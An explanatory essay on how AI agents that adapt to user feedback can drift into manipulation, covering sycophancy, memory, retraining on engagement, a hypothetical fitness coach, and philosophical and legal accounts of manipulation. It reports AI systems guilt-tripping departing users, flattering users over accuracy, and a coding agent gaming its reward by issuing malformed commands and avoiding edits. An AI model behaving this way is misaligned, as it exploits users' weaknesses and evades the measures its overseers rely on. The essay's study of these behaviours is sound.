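# How AI agents that adapt to their users can come to manipulate them

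## How does an AI agent adapt to the person using it?

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal on someone's behalf with little supervision. It plans its own steps and uses tools such as a web browser, a calendar or a messaging service. Many agents also adapt, meaning that a person's responses change how the agent later treats that person or others. Much of these products' usefulness comes from adaptation, but it also creates a safety problem. An agent can get better responses by serving a person well, or by changing what the person believes, wants or does so that they respond more favourably. Such influence is manipulation when it gets around the person's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it, though researchers define the word in several competing ways.

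Adaptation is a loop. The agent receives information about the user, such as a message or a missed workout, and responds. The user reacts by replying, pressing a thumbs-up button, closing the app or coming back the next day. That reaction changes something that shapes the agent's next response. It may change only the text of the current conversation, or a stored note about the user, or the program itself.

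A fitness coach that works this way might be a phone app that reads the user's step count and calendar, proposes a workout each morning, answers questions in a chat window and sends reminders. Its maker might sell subscriptions, and so count a message as a success if the user opens the app again the next day. Real products already have many of these features. Google's Health Coach, released worldwide in May 2026, asks new users about their goals, injuries and equipment, then adjusts its daily suggestions to their progress, readiness to exercise and the weather.

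### Language models, agents and policies

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text of its own. The model is a network of simple connected units, and when it makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). After training, the weights ordinarily stay the same until the developer trains the model again.

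A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that gives it tools and carries out the actions specified in its output. For example, the coach's model might output a request for today's calendar. The software then fetches the calendar and adds it to the model's input.

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next response or action. The model's weights and the text it is given, including the developer's standing instructions, together determine this rule, which nobody writes out in full. Changing either the weights or the text changes what the agent does, so an agent can adapt a good deal without retraining.

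### Adapting within one conversation

A language model produces each reply from the whole conversation so far. If a user answers a 45-minute workout plan with "far too long", that complaint becomes part of the model's input, and the next plan will probably be shorter. The complaint doesn't change the model's weights, so if the app keeps no record, the adjustment disappears when the user starts a new chat.

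Some of this adaptation is personalisation, which *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) defines as a system adapting its behaviour to information it has, or can infer, about an individual user. The paper notes that the model need not have seen that user's information in training, since it shifts from generic to tailored responses during use.

The same responsiveness can lead an agent to accept a user's mistakes. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) reviews experiments in which a simulated user pushes back after a model answers. The models frequently switched to the user's wrong suggestion and compounded the error over later turns. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A sycophantic coach would tell someone with a swollen knee that their planned ten-kilometre run sounds great.

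Users are often right, so a reply that agrees with them is not necessarily sycophantic. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. Sycophancy is still hard to distinguish from ordinary personalisation, as *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) observes. For example, an AI coach that praises a nervous beginner more warmly than an athlete might be sycophantic or might just be adapting to the user.

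### Adapting across conversations, through stored memory

An agent with a memory carries information about the user from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Dreaming* recounts how ChatGPT's memory moved beyond simple note-taking. In April 2024, ChatGPT began saving facts during a chat, mostly after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that reviews past chats and automatically selects what to keep. The 2026 version also revises its entries as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a note that the user went. Users can read and correct a summary of these memories.

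Stored memory reaches the model as text added to its input. Akbulut and colleagues built a simple version for an experiment in which 992 people discussed relationships with a model on five consecutive days. For one group, the researchers generated a running summary of all earlier sessions at the end of each day and placed it in the model's instructions for the next day. The model itself did not change. The fitness coach could work the same way, with a note such as "skips long workouts on Tuesdays" included in its input whenever it plans a workout for a Tuesday.

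Knowing more about a user can also make a model more likely to agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages from invented users, each written to invite agreement. When that user's profile came directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed a persona also raised it, even when the persona was someone else's, while a long stretch of neutral analytical text lowered it slightly. The experiment tested only single replies to fixed messages, so it does not show how agreement changes as a relationship develops.

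### Adapting across many users, through retraining

Developers can also use people's reactions to change the model's weights, usually through reinforcement learning. The model produces responses, each response receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-reward responses more likely. A program can compute the reward for a mathematics problem by checking the answer, but there is no such check for a chat, and most users never rate the responses.

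Developers get around the shortage with a reward model, a second model that learns to predict how people would react. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes one for Meta's AI chatbot. Users can give a message a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. The reward model uses the user's latest message, the reply and up to ten turns of conversation to estimate the chance that the user will give the reply a heart. Developers can then score any reply during training, including replies no user has seen. The chatbot's developers combined this score with two others, for helpfulness and safety, because a predicted heart measures only whether the user is likely to be pleased.

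*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a full cycle of this kind at Meta, for the AI characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team released a model, logged conversations, and had annotators rank alternative replies by how engaging they were. It trained reward models on those rankings and on users' behaviour, then used them to train the next chat model. Before adopting a new version, the team gave it to randomly chosen users for a week and compared their activity with that of users on the old one. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement. The main reward came from annotators' rankings, but the team also chose training examples partly by whether the user gave a thumbs-up and whether they continued the conversation within ten minutes.

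*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding agent whose developer, Cursor, converts users' responses into reward and can ship a retrained version every five hours. A behavior the agent learns from some users in the morning can reach others that afternoon, including people who have never given feedback. A user can inspect and delete a stored memory, but nobody can find and delete a single learned behavior in the model's weights.

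Retraining a model on users' reactions often makes the product better. Cursor also trains a model that suggests code as programmers type. Cursor reports that a new version, trained on which suggestions users accepted, made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

Human feedback does not always reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large datasets in which people chose between alternative replies. People preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where the user had a point. The result also depended on who was judging. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, voters on a public website favoured agreeable replies by 23.4 points, while annotators from five countries, in a dataset designed to study diverse values, slightly favoured the less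 agreeable ones.

What retraining teaches also depends on the planning horizon, which is the number of future steps whose reward the training counts. If the rewards at successive steps are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, training with a horizon of n favors the policy with the highest average value of r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ. Nie and colleagues used a horizon of one, holding the earlier conversation fixed and scoring only the next reply. For a fitness coach, training with a horizon of one day would count only tomorrow's visit. A horizon of a year would also count the visits lost when an irritated user deletes the app, but it would give the coach many more steps in which to influence the user. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, make the latter point about recommender systems, which cannot get someone addicted in a single step but might over many.

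### Two lessons the fitness coach could learn

The simplest way to learn which messages work is a bandit algorithm, named after the slot machine. A gambler in a room of slot machines tries many of them, tracks what each pays, and gradually plays the better-paying ones more. In 2020, the language-learning company Duolingo described using this method to choose among pre-written reminders. Its algorithm counted a reminder as successful if the learner then completed a lesson. The company drew on the results of about 200 million reminders, and within weeks of testing the algorithm, it found that more learners were completing lessons more often.

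*Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of a system much like the imagined coach, involving 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. Each morning an algorithm chose the type and timing of a person's text messages, favouring whatever seemed likely to increase that person's steps over the coming day. Over 24 weeks, daily steps rose by 19% among people who received these messages and by 1.6% among those who received random messages from the same collection, so the choice of message seems to have mattered more than the messages themselves. The trial was small, but the adaptation did what users had signed up for.

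The fitness coach could similarly learn to offer shorter workouts on busy days. When their calendars are full, users ignore a 45-minute plan but often finish a 10-minute one, and people who finish a workout tend to open the app the next day. Short plans therefore earn the coach more reward on those days, so it offers them more often, and users get exercise they would otherwise have missed.

Now suppose some users write that they are thinking of stopping. The coach is a language model, so its replies vary. Most wish the user well, but a few say that the coach has already planned the whole week and would hate to see the user let everyone down. If slightly more people return after the guilt-inducing reply, it gets more reward, and retraining makes it more common for every user who mentions quitting. Memory could have a similar effect on a single user, if the coach saved a note that they came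 back the last time it sounded disappointed. The coach's data records the success of short plans and of guilt in the same way, as a return visit. The reward doesn't measure whether the user was glad to come back or would have been better off stopping.

Messages much like the guilt-laden one already exist. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user in short chats with six companion apps, which offer simulated friendship or romance, and then say goodbye. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies put emotional pressure on the departing user. The sixth, a wellness app, produced no such replies. The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults. People sent an average of 0.93 further messages after the chatbot pleaded that it existed solely for them, compared with 0.23 after an ordinary farewell. Enjoyment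 did not explain the increase, and neither did guilt, perhaps because people had known the chatbot so briefly. Three quarters of those who wrote again after a manipulative farewell repeated that they wanted to leave. A reward based on whether the user carries on within ten minutes would count those messages as successes.

The audit recorded what the apps wrote but could not determine why they wrote it. A designer may have asked for clinginess, but a system can also become manipulative without anyone intending it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this can happen through imitating manipulation in human writing or through learning that manipulation raises its reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that training on the approval of simulated users produced such behaviour in the laboratory.

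Cursor's coding agent shows how easily milder unplanned strategies appear in a working product. At first, its developers discarded training examples in which the agent had issued a malformed command. The agent learned to issue malformed commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed the second habit when monitoring showed the agent editing less and less. A fitness coach that had learned to use guilt would be harder to catch this way, because the metric its maker watches would be improving.

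## What separates legitimate personalisation from manipulation?

The fitness coach could learn to use guilt from the same reward that led it to shorten workouts, so how it learned a behaviour does not settle whether the behaviour is acceptable. Banning adaptation would prevent both. Allowing shorter workouts while ruling out guilt requires an account of what makes influence manipulative, and philosophers have proposed several conflicting accounts.

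### Why personalise at all?

Developers who decide against personalisation still have to choose how a model treats people, and they usually train it on a single reward that averages many raters' preferences. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that this serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like answers with caveats, training pushes the model towards directness and the 40% get answers they like less. Someone with unusual tastes in formality, detail and style is poorly served on all three.

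The averaged reward also favours some norms over others. Models asked to describe a wedding, for example, tend to describe a Western one. Gârbacea concludes that one-size-fits-all systems impose the dominant group's preferences on everyone else without acknowledging it. A fitness coach built for the average customer might assume free evenings, healthy knees and a wish to lose weight, so a night-shift nurse who wants to get stronger would have to correct it every day. Treating everyone alike doesn't prevent influence either. Gârbacea cites research in which nearly 70% more essays stayed neutral on contested questions after prolonged use of language models.

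Personalised models also beat non-personalised ones by 15 to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language tasks. But an agent needs much the same knowledge to suit a person as to exploit them, and many critics think a detailed model of a user is dangerous in itself. Gârbacea takes the objection seriously. An advertisement has to work on a broad audience, whereas a model that knows one person's values, biases and emotional weak points can pick the argument or framing most likely to overcome their resistance. It can also infer political views, illnesses or money troubles from preferences that look harmless.

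Such knowledge can exist well before anyone misuses it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, cite a 2017 newspaper report, based on internal documents, alleging that Facebook could detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "useless" or like "a failure". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements at teenagers, but did not deny that it could. Susser and colleagues conclude that nobody should uncritically accept personalisation as a reason for collecting more data.

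Gârbacea replies that forcing everyone to use a system built for the majority is also manipulation, and that the risks of personalisation are manageable while the harms of refusing it are certain. The first claim uses "manipulation" too broadly. A badly fitting default can leave people worse off without exploiting their weaknesses, and they can often see that it fits badly. Gârbacea's proposal about what an agent may personalise is more useful. Style, format, length and technical level could vary freely, while factual accuracy and safety information would stay the same for everyone, regardless of preference. Sensitive topics, vulnerable people and emotionally charged situations would fall in between and need safeguards.

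A list like this would stop the coach from telling an eager runner that a swollen knee is fine, but it does less to prevent guilt trips. Gârbacea includes tone among the things an agent may freely adjust, and a guilt trip differs from a kind farewell partly in tone. Telling them apart requires looking at how the message affects the person who reads it.

### Influence that stays hidden

Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion, which offers reasons a person can weigh, and coercion, which leaves only one acceptable option. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation is distinguished by concealment, and define it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what had affected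 them. The weaknesses include biases that most people share, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, and an individual's own fears and hopes.

A manipulator can lie, but can also use the truth. Susser and colleagues imagine an advertisement on a health website that gives a doctor's contact details, which seems harmless. Now suppose the doctor is a psychiatrist, and the advertiser shows the advertisement only to people it suspects are depressed, at the hours when they probably feel worst. Susser and colleagues would condemn this as manipulative, even if the wording were the same.

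Susser and colleagues think manipulation is a problem even when the manipulator means well. In one of their examples, which is similar to the fitness coach, a manipulator subtly gets someone to eat better and exercise. That person ends up healthier but no longer understands why they act as they do. Susser and colleagues allow that a large enough benefit, such as saving a life, could justify this harm. Others dispute that manipulation always damages autonomy, and Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous.

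But some manipulation is done openly. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* uses an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father Mike considers dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. Eventually she feels so guilty that she cancels, even though she may know what he is doing.

Susser and colleagues respond to cases like this by suggesting that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a hidden one. Once the target sees what is going on, they take it into account in their deliberation and can discount the pressure as they would any other influence they recognise.

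Klenk's other examples make it hard to accept that manipulation is always hidden. Zaire works in online marketing and knows exactly why advertisements for baby products have begun to follow her around as she approaches thirty. She hasn't planned to have children, but she starts to doubt her decision even though she understands the campaign and does her best to ignore it. The companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues studied also pleaded openly with departing users, and still got extra messages out of them.

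Klenk also has a more theoretical objection. If manipulation must be hidden, then a car salesman who plays on a customer's pride manipulates her only as long as she doesn't notice, and the natural remedy would be to train customers instead of restraining salesmen. Susser and colleagues can answer part of this, since they regard the attempt at concealment as central and say that it has merely failed when the target sees through it. Their answer covers the salesman but not Zaire, whom the advertisements affect even though she sees how they work.

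### Influence that produces faulty beliefs and emotions

Robert Noggle proposed a different test in 1996, which he summarises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). He defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for each. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can fall short too, when someone dwells on a point that matters little to their choice.

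On this account, a guilt trip can be manipulative even when it is open, because what matters is whether the guilt is warranted. The account also allows honest appeals to emotion. A graphic warning about smoking frightens people, but the fear is warranted because smoking is dangerous.

The account needs a standard for what counts as faulty, however, and its supporters disagree about which to use. Noggle's 1996 version uses the influencer's own standard. Mike, in Barnhill's story, sincerely thinks that Janice ought to feel guilty, so by that standard he isn't manipulating her. Other philosophers ask whether the emotion is objectively inappropriate, and by that test he may well be manipulating her. The choice matters a good deal for AI agents, because it is unclear whether a language model has any settled view of how guilty a user should feel about cancelling a subscription.

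Nagging is a harder case. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times can get a parent who fully understands what is happening to give in, without creating any false beliefs or misplaced emotions. Peer pressure and sulking can work the same way, and most people would call all three manipulative.

In a 2025 book, Noggle responds by widening the category from faulty mental states to mistakes. He argues that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. A parent pressured by a teenager still thinks the phone is a bad idea but buys it anyway. This account would bring trickery and pressure under one heading, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry leaves open whether pressure works this way. An exhausted parent might reasonably judge that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone. The parent would then be making no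 mistake, even though the teenager's tactics were the same.

### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

In Klenk's view, whether influence is manipulative depends on why the influencer chose the method. Someone acts manipulatively if they try to get another person to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method shows that person any reasons they have to do so. Klenk first called this carelessness, but changed the term to indifference in a later post, *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "careless" suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care.

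Under Klenk's definition, someone can manipulate a person while caring about that person's good. Parents often have excellent reasons for wanting a toddler in bed and care a lot about the toddler, but they may still choose whatever gets the child upstairs, without minding whether it helps the child see why sleep is a good idea. Klenk counts that as manipulative. The same goes for a salesman who flatters a customer to sell her a car, whether or not she notices the flattery and whether or not the car suits her.

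Critics can object that this view of manipulation is far too broad. Most sellers don't choose their methods in order to reveal a buyer's reasons, so a great deal of ordinary commerce would count as manipulation. Klenk accepts this but doesn't consider it a problem, because on this view calling something manipulative doesn't settle whether it is wrong.

That reply is consistent, but it means that anyone who wants to separate legitimate from illegitimate personalisation needs a second theory to say which manipulation is acceptable. The definition does usefully direct attention to how a product's behaviour came about. Klenk discusses reminders from health apps such as Headspace, which offers guided meditation. The reminders are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they help users see reasons to meditate, but they are if the designers would have sent whatever increased engagement.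 When a learning system is rewarded only for return visits, training selects messages for their effect, regardless of whether they reveal any reasons.

Several philosophers doubt that any definition will cover every case. In a recent book, Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and lacking transparency, which an influence can have to varying degrees. Barnhill suggests that applied ethicists often don't need an agreed definition. They can identify the feature that provoked the complaint and ask whether that sort of influence is objectionable.

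### Four dimensions of manipulation by an AI system

Carroll and colleagues examine four features used in earlier definitions of manipulation (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and find difficulties with including each of them.

An AI system has an incentive to do whatever increases its reward in training. Researchers can map incentives with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from the system's choices, through features of the world, to the reward. If one route from choice to reward passes through a person's mood, the system has an incentive to control that mood. In the coach's diagram, one route would run from the farewell message to the user's guilt, then to tomorrow's visit, then to the reward.

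Training may never discover the manipulative behaviour that an incentive would reward, and a model can also learn to manipulate without an incentive, by imitating people. The diagram is most valuable as an early warning, because a developer can draw it before anyone uses the product. However, it's often difficult to decide what the boxes should be, especially when beliefs and preferences are hard to separate.

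Covertness is the degree to which someone is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires some covertness. They class an influence that people know about as persuasion if people meaningfully assent to it, and as coercion if they don't. An open guilt trip that a user doesn't assent to would then be coercion, which seems wrong because the user can escape it by closing the app. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, treat covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but give guilt trips as an exception. Covertness is also hard to measure, because asking people whether they noticed an influence can prompt them to say yes, and even a system's designers may not understand its strategy.

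On a simple definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying this definition means deciding what would have happened otherwise and which changes are for the worse. For example, it is a political judgement to say that a news app harms its readers by making them more left-wing or by keeping them from drifting to the right.

Some researchers avoid having to judge which influence is legitimate by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that this definition would include a tutoring program that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn more, even though the program's purpose is to change what pupils believe. People can also ask to be influenced, for example when they want a recommender system to get them interested in mathematics.

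### What could a trained policy intend?

Intent is the most contested of the four features, because people rely on it so heavily when they assign blame. Carroll and colleagues define it without reference to consciousness, saying that a system intends a behaviour if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to separate systematic patterns from flukes. An untrained coach that varies its farewells at random will occasionally guilt-trip a user, but it would be odd to call that a strategy.

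Henry Ashton proposes a more exact test, drawn from criminal law, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Three of these conditions are easy to check for the fitness coach. It could have written a friendlier farewell, its data record each return visit, and return visits earn it reward. Foresight is harder to check because a language model has no component where an engineer can look up its prediction, and retraining could make guilt-inducing messages more common without the model forecasting anything when it writes. The evidence of foresight would be much stronger if the coach read a note that expressing disappointment had worked last time and wrote out a plan to try it again.

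Another approach is to judge intention from behaviour alone. Zachary Kenton and colleagues describe agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. One could test the coach by retraining it on simulated users who leave sooner when it makes them feel guilty. If it switches from guilt trips to flattery, its behaviour depends on how it affects users. But a model with fixed weights and no memory might keep producing guilt trips long after they had stopped working. In that case, only the larger system that includes the retraining responds to results, so it is the better candidate for having an intention.

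Some philosophers think a person can manipulate others without consciously planning to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator can aim to get their way while being reckless about how they do it. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents work as a reproach and seem aimed at making the relatives feel guilty, even though Joan doesn't consciously intend this.

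The same entry considers an algorithm that tries out notifications and keeps those that increase engagement. One could say that manipulation needs no intent, that the algorithm doesn't manipulate at all, that it manipulates only in a looser sense, or that the fault lies with a designer who took too little care. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* focuses on non-accidental influence. A learned guilt trip fits that description well, since the coach repeats it because it worked.

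For safety, it is most practical to focus on whether the designer failed to take care. The designer could have acted differently, and we can judge this without settling what goes on inside the model. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) raises the similar possibility of a legal test based on whether harm was foreseeable, as in negligence cases. Carroll and colleagues likewise insist that describing a system as having intent does not excuse the people who built it.

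### Four versions of the fitness coach

The accounts differ most clearly when applied to similar products. For example, each of four AI coaches might have learned its own habit from users' return visits.

The first agent offers a ten-minute workout and explains that the user's calendar is full. The second has inferred from a user's messages that she is lonely on Sunday evenings, and sends her a cheerful invitation to exercise then. Everything in the message is true, but she doesn't know the reason for its timing. The third tells people who want to quit that they would be letting everyone down. The fourth nags a user every morning until he gets out of bed, because he asked it to when he signed up.

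| Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state or mistake | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short workout, with an explanation | No | No | Depends on why the coach offers it |
| Invitation timed for loneliness | Yes, if someone intended it | Unclear | Yes |
| Open guilt trip | No, or a failed attempt | Yes, if the guilt is unwarranted | Yes |
| Nagging on request | No | No | Probably, though it may be harmless |

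No row gets the same clear verdict from all three accounts. The Sunday invitation is the best case for the hidden-influence view because it closely resembles the psychiatrist's advertisement. It is harder to classify as manipulation on Noggle's account because the user acquires no false belief and her loneliness is real. One would have to argue that she gives a passing mood too much weight when deciding whether to exercise.

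The positions reverse for the guilt trip. Nobody is really let down when a customer stops using an app, so the guilt is misplaced, and on Noggle's view that makes it manipulation even though the coach is open about it. Susser and colleagues would have to treat it as a failed attempt at subtler influence.

Nagging on request shows why consent matters. The user has decided to get up, and the nagging helps him act on that decision. It involves no mistake by Noggle's 2025 standard. Klenk's definition probably still applies, since the coach repeats itself for effect and not to remind him of his reasons, but it is hard to see what he could complain about unless he changed his mind and the nagging carried on.

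The short workout is the most surprising entry. If training selected it only because it brings people back, then the coach was indifferent to the user's reasons, and the workout counts as manipulation under Klenk's definition, even though everyone wants to keep it. The explanation that comes with it might be an accident, or training might have kept it because explanations also increase return visits.

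All four coaches earn reward by changing what a user does, and their success is measured in the same way. A developer who looked only for incentives to influence people would therefore flag all four without distinguishing between them.

### Practical questions for telling them apart

Developers and regulators can't wait for philosophers to agree, but their accounts suggest some questions to ask about a particular behaviour. Each question catches cases that another would miss.

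One test is whether the influence would still work if the user were told about it. Suppose the second coach added, "I'm writing now because you are usually lonely on Sunday evenings." Many users would be appalled, and an influence that stops working once explained depended on concealment. The disclosure has to be specific. Susser and colleagues argue that telling people only that they are a target does not neutralise manipulation, because they also need to know who is targeting them, how and why. The lonely user would learn none of this from a general notice that the app "personalises your experience". Guilt trips can pass this test, as Zaire's advertisements do, so passing it doesn't prove that a behaviour is legitimate.

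It also helps to ask whether the message gives the user reasons. A full calendar is a reason to choose a short workout, but the coach's supposed disappointment is a poor reason to keep a subscription. In 2021 Klenk doubted whether machines could aim to reveal reasons, since most of them could not represent cause and effect. Language models present a different difficulty because they can produce a plausible reason for almost anything, so testers need to check whether the reason affects what the model does. A tester could clear the user's calendar and see whether the coach still claims that the day is too busy for a longer session.

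Another consideration is whose goal the influence serves. Susser and colleagues give the example of Uber, which reminded drivers who tried to leave its app how close they were to an earnings target. The reminder appealed to the drivers' wish to reach the target, but it also kept them on the road for the company. With a fitness coaching app, the provider's and the user's interests overlap most of the time, because people who enjoy exercising keep subscribing. It becomes clearer whose goal the app serves when those interests conflict, for example when a user has joined a running club and no longer needs the app.

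Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on a service next month, and later asking whether they approve of how they have changed. Stated wishes are a better guide to people's goals than clicks are, but a company may not want to act on them, and a service that changes people can also lead them to approve of the change. If Susser and colleagues are right that a manipulator can mean well, an influence can be manipulative even when it serves the user's own goal.

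A final question is how easily the user can reverse the adaptation. Gârbacea wants people to be able to view, correct and delete what a system has learned about them, override individual preferences and reset the whole profile. In a related discussion of robots, *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes customisation, where the user sets options such as the voice or the frequency of notifications, from adaptation, where the robot starts the change. Customisation may be more transparent, but it takes effort and disadvantages people without time or technical confidence. An AI coach could combine the two by noticing a pattern and asking before acting on it: "You often skip Tuesdays. Shall I plan shorter sessions?"

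This kind of control lets users change stored notes but not the model's weights, and it does not undo what has already happened to them. A user who wipes her profile would stop getting the Sunday invitations, but she would still get the guilt trip when she tried to leave.

### The line in EU law

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, draws a much narrower line. Article 5 bans manipulative AI practices that have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, but only where significant harm is involved. The ban therefore doesn't cover influence that leaves people no worse off, whereas Susser and colleagues' account treats concealed influence as a concern even when the person benefits.

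The words "or the effect" suggest that a company could not escape the ban simply by showing that it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour, which matters for systems that nobody designed to manipulate. But the ban also refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, and it is unclear what that means when a technique emerged from training. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, writing before the Act was final, proposed interpreting the word using Carroll and colleagues' definition of intent. A system would use a technique purposefully if one could understand the system as reasoning or planning towards an objective. Incidental manipulation would not count.

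On that reading, a developer's innocent intentions would not settle the matter, but a regulator would need evidence of the system's planning, which is hard to obtain from a language model. *Manipulation and the AI Act* instead attributes the designer's intention to the system. This works for an app whose maker wanted it to be clingy. The paper acknowledges that it is harder when a system learns for itself and acts independently of the people who made it.

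The requirement of significant harm may exclude more everyday cases than the question of intent does. A guilt trip that leads someone to pay for a month's subscription and lose a few pleasant evenings would be hard to call significantly harmful. *Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that small losses add up: an evening spent scrolling may only keep someone from doing the laundry, but the same habit can take up years. A coach that changes its users a little at a time could seriously harm them without sending any single message that a court would recognise as harmful.

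## How can gradual influence harm a person's autonomy?

A hypothetical user, Ruth, signs up with an AI fitness coach to keep pace with her running club. The coach earns reward when users return to the app, and users who run with friends return less often. Over ten months, it gradually begins to praise Ruth's solo sessions a little more warmly than her club runs, suggest that she rest on Wednesdays, when the club meets, and emphasize her unbroken streak of daily workouts. None of its messages contains a lie or a threat. By the end, Ruth has left the club, trains alone with the coach for twenty minutes a day, and sincerely says she prefers this.

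A single trick is easier to condemn than gradual influence because the victim usually condemns it too. A shopper who finds out that the "last one in stock" wasn't the last one still wants what she wanted before, and can complain on that basis. Ruth is the person best placed to notice whether the coach has damaged her autonomy, meaning her capacity to form and act on beliefs and values that are her own, but she sees nothing wrong because her wants have changed along with her habits.

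Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe the same difficulty in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their example, a woman called Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and approves of the assistant's influence, though she would have been horrified at the start.

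The earlier Alice isn't necessarily right, because people's earlier selves aren't always better judges. Carroll and colleagues also imagine Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot then keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

A situation is normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. In one example, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now never wants to see conspiracy theories, but he would always want to see them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Most people side with the present Bob. But a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable. If the system had given Bob a taste for opera instead, it might have saved him from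 a dull life. So comparing someone's preferences before and after a change isn't enough to determine whether the change was acceptable.

### Endorsement by higher-order desires

On one account of autonomy, people govern themselves when they act on the desires they want to act on. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, separates first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. Wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act is a second-order volition. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants to act on his desire to abstain, so he takes the drug against his will. A willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to renew the craving if it faded, so in Frankfurt's view he takes the drug freely.

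Ruth does well by this standard. She wants to train alone, and she is glad that this wish is what gets her to exercise. Her position looks even stronger under Frankfurt's later work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he came to rely on a person's "satisfaction" with her motives, meaning an absence of "restlessness or resistance". Ruth feels neither, partly because of the coach's influence.

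Frankfurt knew that other people can produce such satisfaction. In a footnote, he supposes that someone deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and concludes that both may be fully responsible for the drug-taking. Similarly, the coach's maker could deserve all the blame for steering Ruth while her choice remained her own. This position is coherent, but it implies that nothing is wrong with Ruth's autonomy.

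On Frankfurt's account, a contented person can still be harmed by having an unfree will. Although the willing addict acts freely, Frankfurt denies that his will is free, because the craving would win even if he stopped welcoming it. Suppose Ruth began to want to go back to the club, but the thought of breaking her streak kept her at home every time. If the streak had that hold on her all along, her will was unfree even in the months when she was happy. Without second-guessing anyone's happiness, a developer could check whether users who decide to change a habit manage to do it.

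Critics reply that influence can reach second-order desires too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that manipulation may distort a person's judgements about herself as much as her everyday decisions. Using a third level of desires to check the second would raise the same doubt about the third, and so on without end.

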